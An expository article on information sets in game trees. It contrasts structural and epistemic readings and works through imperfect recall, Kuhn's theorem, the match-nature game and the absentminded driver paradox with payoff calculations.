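# Information sets in game trees: what the rules allow and what the player knows

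## Two ways to read an information set

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on the choices of several people. When the order of the choices matters, game theorists draw the situation as a game tree, also known as an extensive-form game. Each point where the tree branches is a node, which represents a position in the game. A node belongs to whoever moves there, either one of the players or "chance" (also called "nature"), a dummy player that moves with fixed probabilities. The branches are the available actions, and every path through the tree ends in a payoff for each player. Branches never rejoin, so only one sequence of moves leads to each node.

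A chess player always knows which node of the game tree she has reached. A poker player does not, because she has to bet without seeing the other hands. To handle hidden moves, game theorists group a player's nodes into information sets, which are usually explained as sets of nodes the player cannot tell apart. Information sets also limit which plans count as strategies, since a strategy has to prescribe the same behaviour at every node of a set. In most games these two readings agree, so nobody needs to ask which of them defines the set. They can differ when players are forgetful, and the answers to several well-known puzzles about such players depend on which reading a writer has in mind.

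### A tree with one hidden move

*From rules to runs* (Li and Wang, 2015) starts with a very small example. Player 1 picks a or b, then player 2 picks c or d. Suppose player 2 gets a payoff of 1 if she answers a with c or b with d, and 0 otherwise.

If player 2 sees player 1's choice, her two nodes are in separate information sets. A pure strategy names one action for each of a player's information sets, so she has four pure strategies, and "c after a, d after b" always wins. If she can't see the choice, the only change to the diagram is a bubble around her two nodes, which makes them one information set. (A bubble can only join nodes that belong to the same player and offer the same actions, since otherwise the player could tell the nodes apart by their actions.) The moves and payoffs stay the same, but the plan that always won is no longer a strategy. She now has only two pure strategies,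 c and d, and neither guarantees a win.

Players can also randomize. A mixed strategy is a lottery over complete plans, from which the player draws once, before play. A behavioural strategy gives a lottery over actions for each information set, and the player draws from it each time she reaches that set. In the hidden version of the game, the two are equivalent for player 2 because she has only one information set and visits it once. If player 1 chooses a with probability x and player 2 chooses c with probability y, player 2's expected payoff is xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). Setting y = 1/2 gives her 1/2 whatever player 1 does.

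All these kinds of strategy obey the same restriction. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997), a pure strategy f must satisfy f(h) = f(h′) whenever the histories h and h′ lie in the same information set, and a behavioural strategy must give each action the same probability at h as at h′. Li and Wang call such a strategy uniform.

### What the bubble stands for

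On the **structural reading**, an information set is part of the rules. The game gives the player the same information at every node in the set and restricts her to strategies that prescribe the same choice at all of them. Li and Wang call this the "rule-view". On the **epistemic reading**, an information set is a fact about what a player knows during actual play, and it contains the nodes she cannot tell apart at a given moment. Li and Wang call this the "run-view", where a run is a course that play can take.

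The two readings differ in what would make the drawing wrong. Say player 1 writes a or b on a slip of paper and hands it to a referee, who then tells player 2 that it is her move. As a statement about the rules, the bubble is correct so long as the referee makes the same announcement in both cases. Now suppose the paper is thin and player 2 can read the letter through it. The bubble is still correct on the structural reading, because the rules have not changed, but it is false on the epistemic reading. Player 2 can in fact play c after a and d after b, although the tree contains no such strategy.

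It is easy to move from one reading to the other without noticing. Li and Wang list three ordinary glosses on the same bubble: player 2 is not informed where she is, she cannot distinguish the histories a and b, and she does not observe player 1's choice. These differ in meaning, though they sound like paraphrases. A player who can read the letter through thin paper observes the choice without the referee having informed her of it. A player who watched player 1 write the letter and then forgot it did observe the choice, but cannot distinguish the histories. A player who saw nothing, but is certain that player 1 would never choose b, knows which history she is in without having observed the choice. Li and Wang conclude that only "not informed" fits the idea of a rule, and that it "barely" does. Distinguishing and observing depend on what a particular player can see, remember or work out.

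Careful writers also use both kinds of language. Piccione and Rubinstein begin by listing what they take a one-player game to involve. One item describes the decision maker's state of mind, saying that he "cannot distinguish among the points in the set he has reached". The next limits his strategies, because he cannot plan different actions for two histories in the same set. The same mix appears in computer science. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), a study of how hard such games are to solve, introduces the nodes of one set as "indistinguishable to the player during the game". The mathematics that follows uses the set as a constraint, requiring a strategy to assign one probability distribution over actions to each information set.

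The choice of reading matters because each has trouble with a different part of the standard theory. Uniformity is easy to justify on the epistemic reading, since nobody can act on a difference she cannot detect. On the structural reading it needs an argument. The referee may have told player 2 the same thing at both nodes, but Li and Wang ask why she should stick to a uniform strategy if she has found out more by her own efforts. A defender of the structural reading can answer that a strategy is by definition a plan the rules permit, and that reading through thin paper is cheating. This answer works less well when the extra knowledge comes from thinking or from remembering one's own plan, because no ordinary rule forbids either.

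### Perfect recall, imperfect recall and absentmindedness

The formal theory represents memory with a condition on information sets. Piccione and Rubinstein define a player's experience at her node h, exp(h), as the ordered list of her own information sets that she passed on the way to h and the action she took at each, followed by the set that contains h. A player has **perfect recall** if exp(h) = exp(h′) for any two nodes h and h′ in the same information set. If the condition fails anywhere, the game has **imperfect recall**.

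Player 2 in the small tree has perfect recall. She does not know what player 1 did, but she never knew it, and at both nodes her own record contains only the information set she is in. A player who does not know other players' moves has imperfect information but can still have perfect recall.

Battigalli and Generoso (2022) illustrate imperfect recall with a one-player example in *Information Flows and Memory in Games*. Alice leaves home and either locks the door or does not. Later she cannot remember which, and she has to decide whether to go back and check. Her two later nodes form one information set, but her experience includes "lock" at one and "not lock" at the other. A player can also forget a move she did not make, as in the match-nature game, where she sees the chance move and later forgets it.

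**Absentmindedness** is a more drastic failure, in which a single path through the tree passes through the same information set more than once. The standard example is a driver who passes two motorway exits and cannot tell at either one whether it is the first or the second. His experience at the first exit is the set alone, and at the second it is the set, then "continue", then the set again. The second list is longer, so absentmindedness always violates perfect recall. Some authors exclude it from the start. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026), for example, assumes that players always know how many actions have taken place, so they can tell apart any two nodes on the same path.

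These definitions compare lists of sets and actions and don't refer to a mind, so a program could check them without any information about what the game represents. But their names and the explanations given for them are psychological. The 2026 paper explains perfect recall as the assumption that a player "never forgets information they previously acquired". Harold Kuhn, who introduced the condition in 1953, tried to present it as a matter of the rules. In a passage that Battigalli and Generoso quote, he described each player as "allowed by the rules of the game to remember everything he knew" at earlier moves, along with his own earlier choices. Battigalli and Generoso object that memory is a personal attribute, and that it is unclear how rules could stop anyone from remembering.

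Their objection seems right for a single human being, though rules can forbid notes. It has less force if the "player" is a group. Isbell suggested in 1957 that the decision maker might be an organization whose agents share the same interests and act on different occasions, each following instructions. In such an organization, "forgetting" may mean only that one agent cannot tell the next what happened, and the rules can settle that. Piccione and Rubinstein point out another possibility that involves no loss of memory. A driver at the 17th exit may have a perfect picture of every junction in his head and still be unable to infer that this is the 17th.

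The same information set can have different causes, so Battigalli and Generoso call information sets hybrids. Alice's uncertainty comes partly from her poor memory and partly from rules that give her no reminder, and the tree does not separate the two. A tree that satisfies perfect recall is ambiguous in the same way. It may describe players with perfect memories, or a game that keeps reminding its players of everything they have learned, in which case their memories hardly matter.

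### Kuhn's theorem

Kuhn's theorem, the main result about recall, is that in a game with perfect recall every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural strategy, one that leads to each node with the same probability whatever the other players do. Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, note that Kuhn also proved the converse, which most textbooks leave out: if every mixed strategy has a behavioural equivalent, the game has perfect recall. The theorem is very useful in practice because behavioural strategies can be much simpler to specify. A player with 20 information sets and two actions at each has 2²⁰ pure strategies, over a million, but a behavioural strategy for her needs only 20 probabilities.

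Alice's case shows why the theorem needs perfect recall. Suppose that at breakfast she tosses a coin to choose between the plans "lock, then don't check" and "leave unlocked, then check". Under this mixed strategy, she never checks a locked door and never leaves an unlocked one unchecked. Under a behavioural strategy, she locks with probability p and later checks with probability q. She then checks a locked door with probability pq and leaves an unlocked one unchecked with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Both probabilities are zero only if p = 1 and q = 0, or p = 0 and q = 1. In either case she always follows the same plan, so no behavioural strategy reproduces the coin toss.

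If Alice could remember what she did, she could lock with probability 1/2 and check exactly when she had not locked. The general construction also conditions on the player's own earlier moves. The probability of action a at information set I is the total weight that the mixed strategy puts on plans that make the player's own moves leading to I and then choose a, divided by the total weight on all plans that make those moves. (If no plan in the lottery makes them, any probabilities will do.) This requires a single list of own moves leading to I, which perfect recall guarantees. Alice's later information set has two such lists, one with "lock" in it and one without.

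To carry out her mixed strategy, Alice has to know which plan she drew when the time comes to check or not. But if she knows she drew "leave unlocked, then check", she can infer that the door is unlocked, and the information set no longer describes what she knows. On the structural reading there is no conflict, because each plan in the lottery prescribes the same action at both of her nodes, and that is all the rules require. On the epistemic reading, the information set misdescribes what she knows. *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games*, a thesis on this question, makes the general point that when perfect recall fails, strategies can contain information beyond what the information sets describe, and adding that information splits the sets into smaller ones that satisfy perfect recall.

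Converting in the other direction, from behavioural strategies to mixed ones, requires a weaker condition. Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, report that every behavioural strategy has a mixed equivalent as long as there is no absentmindedness. The player can toss all her coins in advance, one for each information set, and record the results as a plan. This method fails with absentmindedness because one set may need several tosses. The absentminded driver has two pure strategies, to exit wherever he is or to continue wherever he is, so no lottery over them makes him leave at the second exit. If he tosses a fair coin at each exit, he leaves at the second with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. A behavioural strategy also can't reproduce a lottery between the two pure ones, because if he randomizes separately at each exit, he will sometimes leave at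 the second. For such games, Isbell allowed lotteries over behavioural strategies, with one draw before play and further draws during it.

### When every information set is a single node

A game has perfect information when each information set contains exactly one node, as in chess. The choice between the two readings then makes almost no difference. Uniformity, the requirement that a player act alike at every node in a set, is met trivially, and perfect recall holds automatically because each node has only one history. The information set identifies the player's node, and the node fixes the whole past, so she can learn nothing more about her position by peeking or by inference. Forgetting earlier moves does her no harm either, provided she takes in what the game supplies when she moves. Li and Wang prove a version of this in their formal model, which derives what players know from the rules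 and the players' abilities. They show that in games of perfect information, the structure of the rules and the structure of actual play match closely enough that the same statements about knowledge and action hold in both, whatever the players' powers of observation.

There is no such general guarantee for larger information sets. Perfect recall removes most of the trouble, and Piccione and Rubinstein think the choice of interpretation doesn't matter under perfect recall. Li and Wang disagree, arguing that even a player with a perfect memory may work out more than her information set shows.

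### How the question arose

Information sets have been standard since John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's book of 1944. Kuhn added his theorem and the distinction between perfect and imperfect recall in 1953, and Isbell's paper on teams and randomization followed in 1957. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, traditional game theory then excluded imperfect recall. They took it up again in 1997 with the absentminded driver and the match-nature game. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), a reply to the many responses, they wrote that they had aimed to point out that the usual model suffers from "major ambiguities in its interpretation". Joseph Halpern's *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees*, also from 1997, traced the match-nature puzzle to the information sets, which can misdescribe what a player knows if she knows her current strategy and may change it. Li and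 Wang named the two readings in 2015.

Rubinstein drew a related contrast in 1991, about games as a whole. He argued that a good game-theoretic model describes the relevant factors as the decision makers perceive them, and need not represent the physical rules of the world. This contrast is separate from the one between the structural and epistemic readings, because people can perceive the rules as well as their own position. But it affects how serious a flaw a hybrid information set is. If the tree is meant to be Alice's own picture of her situation, her bad memory belongs in it as much as the door does. Battigalli and Generoso instead want a description of the rules that stays the same whoever is playing, so her memory has to be represented elsewhere.

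## A player who forgets what chance did but can change plans

In Piccione and Rubinstein's match-nature game, the player forgets something she saw, whereas Alice forgot something she had done. The game has one player, one chance move and no absentmindedness.

Chance moves to node x1 or node x2 with probability 1/2 each, and the player sees which. At either node she can stop, for a payoff of 2, or continue. If she continues, she forgets chance's move and must choose between L and R. She is then at x3 if she came from x1 and at x4 if she came from x2, and these two nodes form one information set. At x3, L gives a payoff of 3 and R gives −6. At x4, L gives −2 and R gives 4. Halpern and Pass call this the "match nature" game because a player who continues does best if she matches nature's move.

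With three information sets and two actions at each, the player has eight pure strategies. Two of them stop at both x1 and x2 and have the same result, which leaves seven cases.

| At x1 | At x2 | At {x3, x4} | Payoff after x1 | Payoff after x2 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | continue | R | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| continue | stop | L | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| stop | stop | L or R | 2 | 2 | 2 |
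| continue | continue | L | 3 | −2 | 0.5 |
| stop | continue | L | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| continue | continue | R | −6 | 4 | −1 |
| continue | stop | R | −6 | 2 | −2 |

The best plan, worth 3, is to stop at x1, continue at x2 and play R (the R plan). The next best, worth 2.5, is to continue at x1, stop at x2 and play L (the L plan).

Randomizing does not help. If she plays R with probability r, continuing is worth 3 − 9r from x1 and 6r − 2 from x2. Stopping gives her 2, so continuing is better from x1 only if r is below 1/9, and from x2 only if r is above 2/3. No r meets both conditions, and if she continues from only one side, she does at least as well by always playing the winning action for that side. Piccione and Rubinstein prove more generally that without absentmindedness, some pure strategy does at least as well as any behavioural one, a result they credit to Isbell.

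### Second thoughts at x1

Piccione and Rubinstein call a strategy time consistent if the player never reaches an information set at which, given her beliefs, a different strategy for the rest of the game would give her a higher expected payoff. The R plan is not time consistent. A player who follows it stops at x1 and gets 2, but she would get 3 by continuing and then playing L, so she would like to switch to the L plan. The L plan is not time consistent either, because at x2 she would get 2 by stopping as planned and 4 by continuing and then playing R.

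Every strategy fails. Chance takes her to x1 half the time and to x2 half the time, whatever she has planned. To do her best, she must play L for certain from x1 and R for certain from x2.

This is odd, because her tastes have not changed and her plan already allowed for the possibility of reaching x1. With perfect recall, an optimal plan always remains optimal when the player reconsiders it. Piccione and Rubinstein explain the difference by the timing of the decision. A player who waits until x1 or x2 to decide what to do later has more information than one who plans before play. They say a complete model should state whether she can choose when to decide, and how far she can use what she knows at x1 or x2 to influence her later choice. They also concede that their test is very demanding. It presumes that she can commit herself at x1 to a later action, which is naive to expect if she knows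 that she may revise her plan again.

### What the player knows once she has switched

Suppose she starts with the R plan and does revise it. After x1 she switches to the L plan, continues, plays L and gets 3. After x2 she keeps the R plan and gets 4. On average she gets 3.5.

No row of the table contains 3.5, and randomizing over the rows could not produce it. To get it, she would have to play L at x3 and R at x4, which would violate uniformity. If x3 and x4 were separate information sets, as they would be with perfect recall, she would get 3.5, which is 0.5 more than her best payoff here. Better recall never lowers the best payoff in a one-player game (*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, 2024), because a player with finer information sets can still use every strategy she had before.

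Halpern explained in 1997 how a forgetful player can do as well as one who remembers everything, and he goes through the argument again in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory* (2003).

1. At x1 the player knows what chance did, and she switches from the R plan to the L plan.
2. She continues and forgets chance's move, but she remembers which plan she is now using.
3. At {x3, x4} she finds that she is using either the L plan or the R plan. If it is the L plan, she must have switched. She only switches at x1, so she is at x3.
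4. If it is the R plan, she did not switch. She came from x2 and is at x4.

So she can tell the two nodes apart after all, and she acts differently at them. Halpern concludes that a player who can switch plans and remember having switched can simulate perfect recall. Piccione and Rubinstein had ruled out external devices for keeping track of lost information, such as written notes, but a remembered change of plan serves the same purpose and isn't external.

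Halpern asks, "What entitles a modeler to put an ellipse around x3 and x4?" On the epistemic reading, nothing does, because this player knows which node she has reached. Similarly, Halpern and Moses say in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Games Using Knowledge-Based Programs* that the usual argument for uniformity no longer holds if a player can arrange to act differently at nodes in the same information set.

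The apparent inconsistency therefore comes from changing how the game is read halfway through. The figure of 3 is calculated under the structural limit, which makes the planner choose one action for both x3 and x4, while the figure of 3.5 is calculated without that limit. If the rules do impose it, the player at x1 cannot switch to L at x3 while keeping R at x4. If she can switch and remember it, then switching is strictly speaking one of the actions in the game, as Halpern notes, and the tree ought to include it. Someone planning before play in that larger game can also see this option, so her best plan is worth 3.5 from the start and she has no reason to abandon it at x1.

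Halpern requires the modeler to state whether the player may switch plans and whether she keeps track of her current plan. He records the answers in her "local state", a description of what she has in mind that is separate from the game tree. He says the time inconsistency disappears whatever the answers are.

As with Alice's coin toss, the information set can misdescribe what the player knows even if she never switches plans. If she remembers that she is following the R plan, she can infer at {x3, x4} that she is at x4. Knowing this doesn't raise her payoff, since she plays R there anyway and gets the 4 shown in the table. To get from 3 to 3.5, she has to arrive at the set with different plans depending on what chance did.

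### Battigalli's objection to the switch

Suppose instead that the player can change her mind at x1 but will not remember doing so. She continues, intending to play L. At {x3, x4} she remembers only her original plan to play R, so she plays R and gets −6. A player who does this every time she reaches x1 averages −1, much worse than if she had kept to the original plan.

In *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, Battigalli (1997) argues that this is the natural way to understand the problem. His version of the game adds an opening choice between taking 3 and playing on. If the player plays on, chance moves left or right and she sees the result. Leaving then gives her 2. If she goes down instead, she forgets chance's move and picks L or R. L gives her 5 if chance went left, R gives her 6 if chance went right, and a wrong guess gives her nothing. The best plan is to play on, leave after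 left, and go down after right and pick R, for an expected payoff of (2 + 6)/2 = 4.

By Piccione and Rubinstein's test, she should reconsider after chance moves left, go down and pick L. Battigalli finds it hard to see how she could do this. When she came to pick L or R, she would see no sign that she had departed from her plan. For Battigalli, part of having a plan is supposing that you have followed it unless you see a sign that you haven't. So she will think that chance moved right, and she will pick R.

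He thinks the objection is even more compelling if the "player" is a team in which one person makes every decision except the last, and a colleague chooses between L and R. If the first person goes down after chance goes left, the colleague will infer that chance went right, because the plan says to go down only in that case. The first person cannot correct this mistake.

Battigalli therefore proposes a weaker test, constrained time consistency. A player who reconsiders at an information set may change her action there. She may also change her planned actions at later sets that the original plan would never reach, because on reaching one she would know that something had changed. But she must expect to follow the original plan at any later set it can reach.

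The R plan passes this test in the match-nature game. It can reach {x3, x4} through x2, so a player at x1 must assume that she will play R there. Continuing from x1 would then give her −6 instead of 2. At x2 she prefers 4 to 2, and at {x3, x4} she believes that she is at x4, where R is right. Battigalli proves that every optimal plan also passes, and that his test agrees with the ordinary test when the player has perfect recall.

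But some inferior plans also pass. A player who has settled on the L plan and finds herself at x2 must expect to play L if she continues. That would give her −2, so she stops and takes 2. The L plan is therefore stable, although it is worth only 2.5 when 3 was available. In Battigalli's own game, the inferior plan of going down after left and picking L, worth 3.5, also passes. His test establishes that the parts of a plan support one another, but not that the plan was a good choice.

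A plan to stop at both x1 and x2 is harder to judge. This plan never reaches {x3, x4}, so the test lets the player revise her behaviour there, and the plan fails the test because at x1 she could continue and play L for 3. The justification is that she will be surprised to find herself at {x3, x4} and will realize that a new plan is in force. But she would have had just as good a reason to depart from the plan at x2, and then the new plan would call for R. She can therefore infer that she changed her mind, but not where. Battigalli is cautious about such signals, writing that the player "may at least hope" to send them, and he discusses another game in which one might doubt that the signal would work.

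### The officer who can send an order

In their reply to Battigalli, Piccione and Rubinstein accept that his test suits a team whose members have trouble communicating. But they argue that someone who can't pass on information may still be able to pass on instructions. In their example, one officer can see the battlefield and another, who is in charge of the artillery, cannot. The first officer may be unable to describe the enemy's position but still able to tell the second whether to open fire. Similarly, a person might receive a situation report too detailed to memorize but still remember her conclusion about what to do later.

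The example answers Battigalli's question about how the change of plan could take effect. A player at x1 may completely forget chance's move but still remember the instruction "play L", so forgetting the facts does not always mean forgetting the decision based on them.

It is less successful as a defence of the tree. In the match-nature game, chance has only two possible moves, and each calls for a different instruction. If the artillery officer knows how his colleague decides, he can infer from an order to play L that chance moved to x1, so the order gives him as much information as the description would have. If there were four possible enemy positions and two of them called for fire, an order to fire would give him less information than a description. He could rule out two positions but would not know which of the other two the enemy held.

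Even if he draws no conclusions and simply obeys, the team will play L at x3 and R at x4, which no strategy in the tree allows. The tree is therefore wrong on the structural reading too, because it leaves out a channel through which orders can pass. Once the tree includes that channel, the team can plan from the beginning to use it and expect a payoff of 3.5. Piccione and Rubinstein do not claim that the original tree contains such a channel. They take the disagreement as further evidence that the model needs more detail, including whether a player recalls his own strategy, before anyone can say which test of consistency is appropriate. Their position is fairly close to Halpern's.

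### Even the original plan has to be remembered

Halpern and Pass show that the payoffs determine whether a player who sticks to the R plan needs special memory, and whether the trouble begins only when players are free to change their plans.

Game theorists usually assume, often without saying so, that players know their own strategies. In a one-player game with perfect recall, this assumption is hardly needed. A player who forgot her plan could work out the best plan again at each information set and follow it. If several plans were best, any of them would do. In the match-nature game as it stands, she can do the same as long as she remembers the rules and payoffs. Only one plan is worth 3, so at {x3, x4} she can reconstruct it and play R.

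If L instead pays −6 and R pays 3 after x2, the two sides of the tree become mirror images. On either side, the correct action pays 3 and the wrong one pays −6. The L and R plans are now each worth (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5. At {x3, x4}, a player who has forgotten which plan she chose can work out that both were optimal, but she still cannot tell whether to play L or R, because the plans differ there.

If she is equally likely to play either, continuing is worth (3 − 6)/2 = −1.5, so she should have stopped. Continuing beats stopping only if her chance of matching correctly is above 8/9. Halpern and Pass suggest that a prudent player might therefore stop at both x1 and x2 and settle for 2. Remembering her plan is worth half a point to her, even though she made it before chance moved and it therefore contains no information about what chance did.

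She could avoid the problem with a fixed habit, such as always preferring the plan that ends in R when two plans tie. That would work, but she would have to keep the habit until she reached {x3, x4}, where it would serve the same purpose as remembering her plan. The information set doesn't show whether she has such a habit or memory. For the same reason, when defining equilibrium, Halpern and Pass distinguish players who commit to a strategy before play from those who can reconsider it.

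### When optimal plans stay consistent

Some kinds of forgetting cause no conflict between the best plan before play and the best plan at the time. Piccione and Rubinstein give a condition that rules out the conflict in one-player games without absentmindedness. If the paths to any two histories in the same information set part at a chance move, the player must have passed through the same information sets on both. When this condition holds, a behavioural strategy is optimal if and only if it is time consistent.

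In Battigalli's plainer statement of the condition, the player always remembers what she knew about chance moves but may forget her own choices. Alice's problem with the forgotten door satisfies the condition because it contains no chance move. The match-nature game violates it because the paths to x3 and x4 separate at a chance move, and the player's experience includes the set {x1} on one path and {x2} on the other.

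The proof shows why chance matters. Suppose that an optimal plan is not time consistent, so that at some information set X the player would gain by switching to a new plan. A combined plan follows the new plan from X onwards and the old one everywhere else. It may prescribe different actions at two nodes of some later set, one after X and one not. The paths to those nodes cannot split at a chance move, because the condition would then put X on both paths or on neither. So they split at one of the player's own moves, where a plan without randomization takes only one branch. Play can reach at most one of the two nodes, so the conflicting instructions don't affect the outcome. The combined plan can therefore be rewritten as a permitted strategy that beats the supposedly optimal plan, which is a contradiction.

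The same construction applies to the match-nature game, with x1 as the point where she switches plans. The combined plan plays L at x3 and R at x4, chance alone decides which of them she reaches, and the conflict is real. This is the 3.5 plan again.

The condition also excludes the opposite failure, in which a plan is time consistent but not optimal. In an example like Piccione and Rubinstein's, chance decides whether a traveller comes to a bridge before a tunnel or after it. She can tell a bridge from a tunnel, but when she reaches either one she cannot remember whether she has already passed the other. Suppose the payoff is 2 for stopping at the first landmark, −2 for stopping at the second, and 1 for going past both. The best plan is to stop at whichever comes first. But if she plans to go past both, then on reaching the bridge she will think it equally likely to be her first landmark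 or her second. Stopping would then have an expected payoff of (2 − 2)/2 = 0, less than the 1 she gets by going on, and the same is true at the tunnel. She therefore has no reason to change the bad plan at either landmark, because as far as she knows she may already have passed the place to stop.

Later work found how far the condition can be relaxed. Kline (2005), in *Imperfect recall and the relationships between solution concepts in extensive games*, describes Piccione and Rubinstein's result in terms of "occurrence memory", meaning that a player recalls everything she observed but may forget what she did. A weaker requirement, A-loss recall, lets her forget observations too, if she has also forgotten an action of her own that separates the paths she cannot tell apart. Suppose Alice chooses between a museum and a park, makes some decision there, and later cannot remember where she went.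 Occurrence memory fails because she has forgotten an information set she passed through, but A-loss recall holds because she has also forgotten her own choice of where to go. Piccione and Rubinstein's own wording also allows this case, since it only concerns paths that split at a chance move. In the match-nature game, no forgotten action separates x3 from x4, because the player continued in both cases and only the chance move differed.

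Kline had shown earlier, in *Minimum memory for equivalence between ex ante optimality and time-consistency* (2002), that A-loss recall is enough to make optimal and time-consistent plans coincide. It is also necessary in the sense that, whenever it fails, the two differ for some payoffs. For other payoffs, the optimal plan may still be time-consistent. If stopping had a payoff of 5 in the match-nature game, the player would plan to stop at both x1 and x2 and never have reason to change that plan, even though her memory would be no better.

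The same property makes optimal plans easier to compute. Gimbert (2025), in *Simplifying imperfect recall games*, notes that one-player games with imperfect recall are NP-hard to solve even without absentmindedness, so no efficient general method is known. Games with A-loss recall can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the game. Gimbert shows how to convert other games without absentmindedness into equivalent ones with A-loss recall, partly by reordering the actions, but the converted game can be exponentially larger than the original.

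## The absentminded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein found that the absentminded driver's best plan for his trip looks wrong to him while he is carrying it out. The player in the match-nature game has difficulty because she forgets a chance move, but the driver's trip has no chance move, and nothing happens on it that he did not foresee.

A driver is sitting in a bar, planning his trip home. To get home he has to leave the highway at the second exit, for a payoff of 4. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0. If he drives past both exits he can't turn back, and he spends the night at a motel at the end of the highway, for a payoff of 1. The exits look alike, and at either one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. He knows all this before he sets out. In the game tree, the two exits form one information set.

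### Planning without dice

If the driver has no way to randomize, he has only two plans. He can plan to exit, in which case he leaves at the first exit and gets 0, or plan to continue, in which case he ends up at the motel and gets 1. Continuing once and then exiting would give him 4, but no strategy in the tree does that, so he decides to continue.

When he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, because his plan takes him past both. Leaving now would be worth (0 + 4)/2 = 2 and continuing is worth 1, so he wants to leave.

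People often abandon plans because their tastes change or they learn something about the world. The driver's tastes have not changed, and he has learned nothing new, since he knew at the bar that he would reach an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein see a conflict between two reasonable principles. One is that a person who has chosen the best plan need not check it again unless his information or preferences change. The other is that a person should always do what has the highest expected payoff given his current beliefs.

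The figure of 2 is arithmetically correct. If a passenger picked one of the two exits at random and, without warning, grabbed the wheel and left there, the average payoff over many trips would be 2, twice what the driver gets on his own. But the driver can't do the same, because his reason for leaving at this exit is just as good at the other one. If he acts on it, he leaves at the first exit every time and gets 0. Once he realizes this, he will conclude that he must be at the first exit now, since he would never have got past it, and that he had better continue. But a driver who reasons like that would have continued at the first exit too, so he can no longer be sure where he is.

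### Planning with dice

A behavioural strategy for the driver is a single number p, his chance of continuing at an exit, with a fresh draw each time. He gets home if he continues once and then leaves, which has probability p(1 − p), and he reaches the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is

p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p².

Flipping a fair coin would give him an expected payoff of 1.25, which is more than he gets at the motel. The expected payoff is highest where its slope, 4 − 6p, is zero. This happens at p = 2/3, which gives a payoff of 4/3.

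Under this plan he comes to the first exit on every trip and to the second on two trips out of three. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore have him believe, when he reaches an exit, that it is the first with probability 3/5. Now suppose that he can choose a new chance of continuing, r, for this exit and any later one. If he is at the first exit, the whole trip is still ahead of him and r is worth 4r − 3r². If he is at the second, r is worth r + 4(1 − r) = 4 − 3r. His expected payoff is

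(3/5)(4r − 3r²) + (2/5)(4 − 3r) = (8 + 6r − 9r²)/5.

Keeping r at 2/3 gives him an expected payoff of 8/5, but the maximum is 9/5, at r = 1/3. So he would now rather leave with probability 2/3 than with the 1/3 he planned.

Acting on this preference makes him worse off. If he resets his chance of continuing to 1/3 whenever he reaches an exit, he uses p = 1/3 for the whole trip, and his average payoff is 1, the same as if he had driven straight to the motel.

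The conflict arises unless the driver is certain that he is at the first exit. If he assigns probability α to being there, his best r is (7α − 3)/(6α), or 0 when that is negative. This equals the original plan's 2/3 only if α = 1. Such certainty would be strange, since the plan takes him past the first exit two times out of three.

The trouble also arises when the best plan doesn't require dice. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, the player makes three choices between L and R and cannot tell the first from the second, though he recognizes the third. Playing L three times pays 1, playing L, R, R pays 3, and everything else pays 0. His best plan is to play L throughout, even if he has dice. But when he reaches either of the first two choices, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so switching to R for the rest of the game seems to be worth 3/2.

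### The only time-consistent plan

A time-consistent plan has to be one that the driver does not want to reset. If his plan is p, he reaches the second exit p times for every visit to the first, so his belief in the first exit is 1/(1 + p). Putting this into the formula for the best r gives

r = 2/3 − p/2.

As before, a driver who plans to continue with probability 2/3 wants to switch to 1/3. If he had planned 1/3 from the start, he would want to switch to 1/2, and from 1/2 he would want to switch to 5/12. These corrections converge to 4/9, the only value at which r and p are equal. The only time-consistent plan is therefore to continue with probability 4/9 and exit with probability 5/9. (One sentence in Piccione and Rubinstein's reply to their critics mistakenly gives the probability of continuing as 5/9.) The time-consistent plan has an expected payoff of 32/27, or about 1.19, compared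 with 4/3 for the best plan. The match-nature game, by contrast, had no time-consistent strategy.

The driver leaves too often under this plan because his calculation counts the second exit twice. His expected payoff at an exit, multiplied by 1 + p, is (4r − 3r²) + p(4 − 3r). The first term is the value of the whole trip, which already includes the payoff from the second exit, and the second term adds that payoff again. Leaving is the right choice at the second exit, so the double counting makes leaving look better than it is.

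A commenter on Wei Dai's forum post *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009) found double counting in a slightly different calculation. If the driver supposes that he has been using r all along, his belief in the first exit becomes 1/(1 + r) and his expected payoff becomes (8r − 6r²)/(1 + r). This is largest at about r = 0.53, which is yet another answer. The commenter thought the formula was right for a driver taking bets offered separately at each exit, but that it was the wrong thing to maximize, because a trip past both exits involves two decisions and only one payoff.

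### Who controls the other exit?

Most of the published replies appeared in a 1997 symposium in *Games and Economic Behavior*. Piccione and Rubinstein sorted them by whether the driver plans before he sets out and whether he can control at one exit what he will do at a later one. The replies include Aumann, Hart and Perry's *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Gilboa's *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997) and Halpern's *On Ambiguities in the Interpretation of Game Trees*. Battigalli devised a constrained test that applies to the driver and to other games.

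| Approach | Plan made at the bar? | What the driver can change at an exit | Stable chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time consistency (Piccione and Rubinstein) | Yes | This exit and any later one | 4/9 |
| Constrained time consistency (Battigalli) | Yes | This exit only | 2/3 |
| Action-optimality (Aumann and colleagues) | Yes | This exit only | 2/3 |
| Two agents (Gilboa) | No | This exit only | 2/3 |
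| Reconsidering at the first visit (Halpern) | Yes | This exit and the next, but only when he is at the first | 2/3 |

Four of the five approaches restore the original plan, but this is weaker agreement than it appears because their assumptions about the driver are incompatible. Bart Lipman, another contributor to the symposium, described a driver who expects to follow at later exits whatever strategy he picks now. For this driver, 4/9 is the consistent answer.

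### One exit at a time

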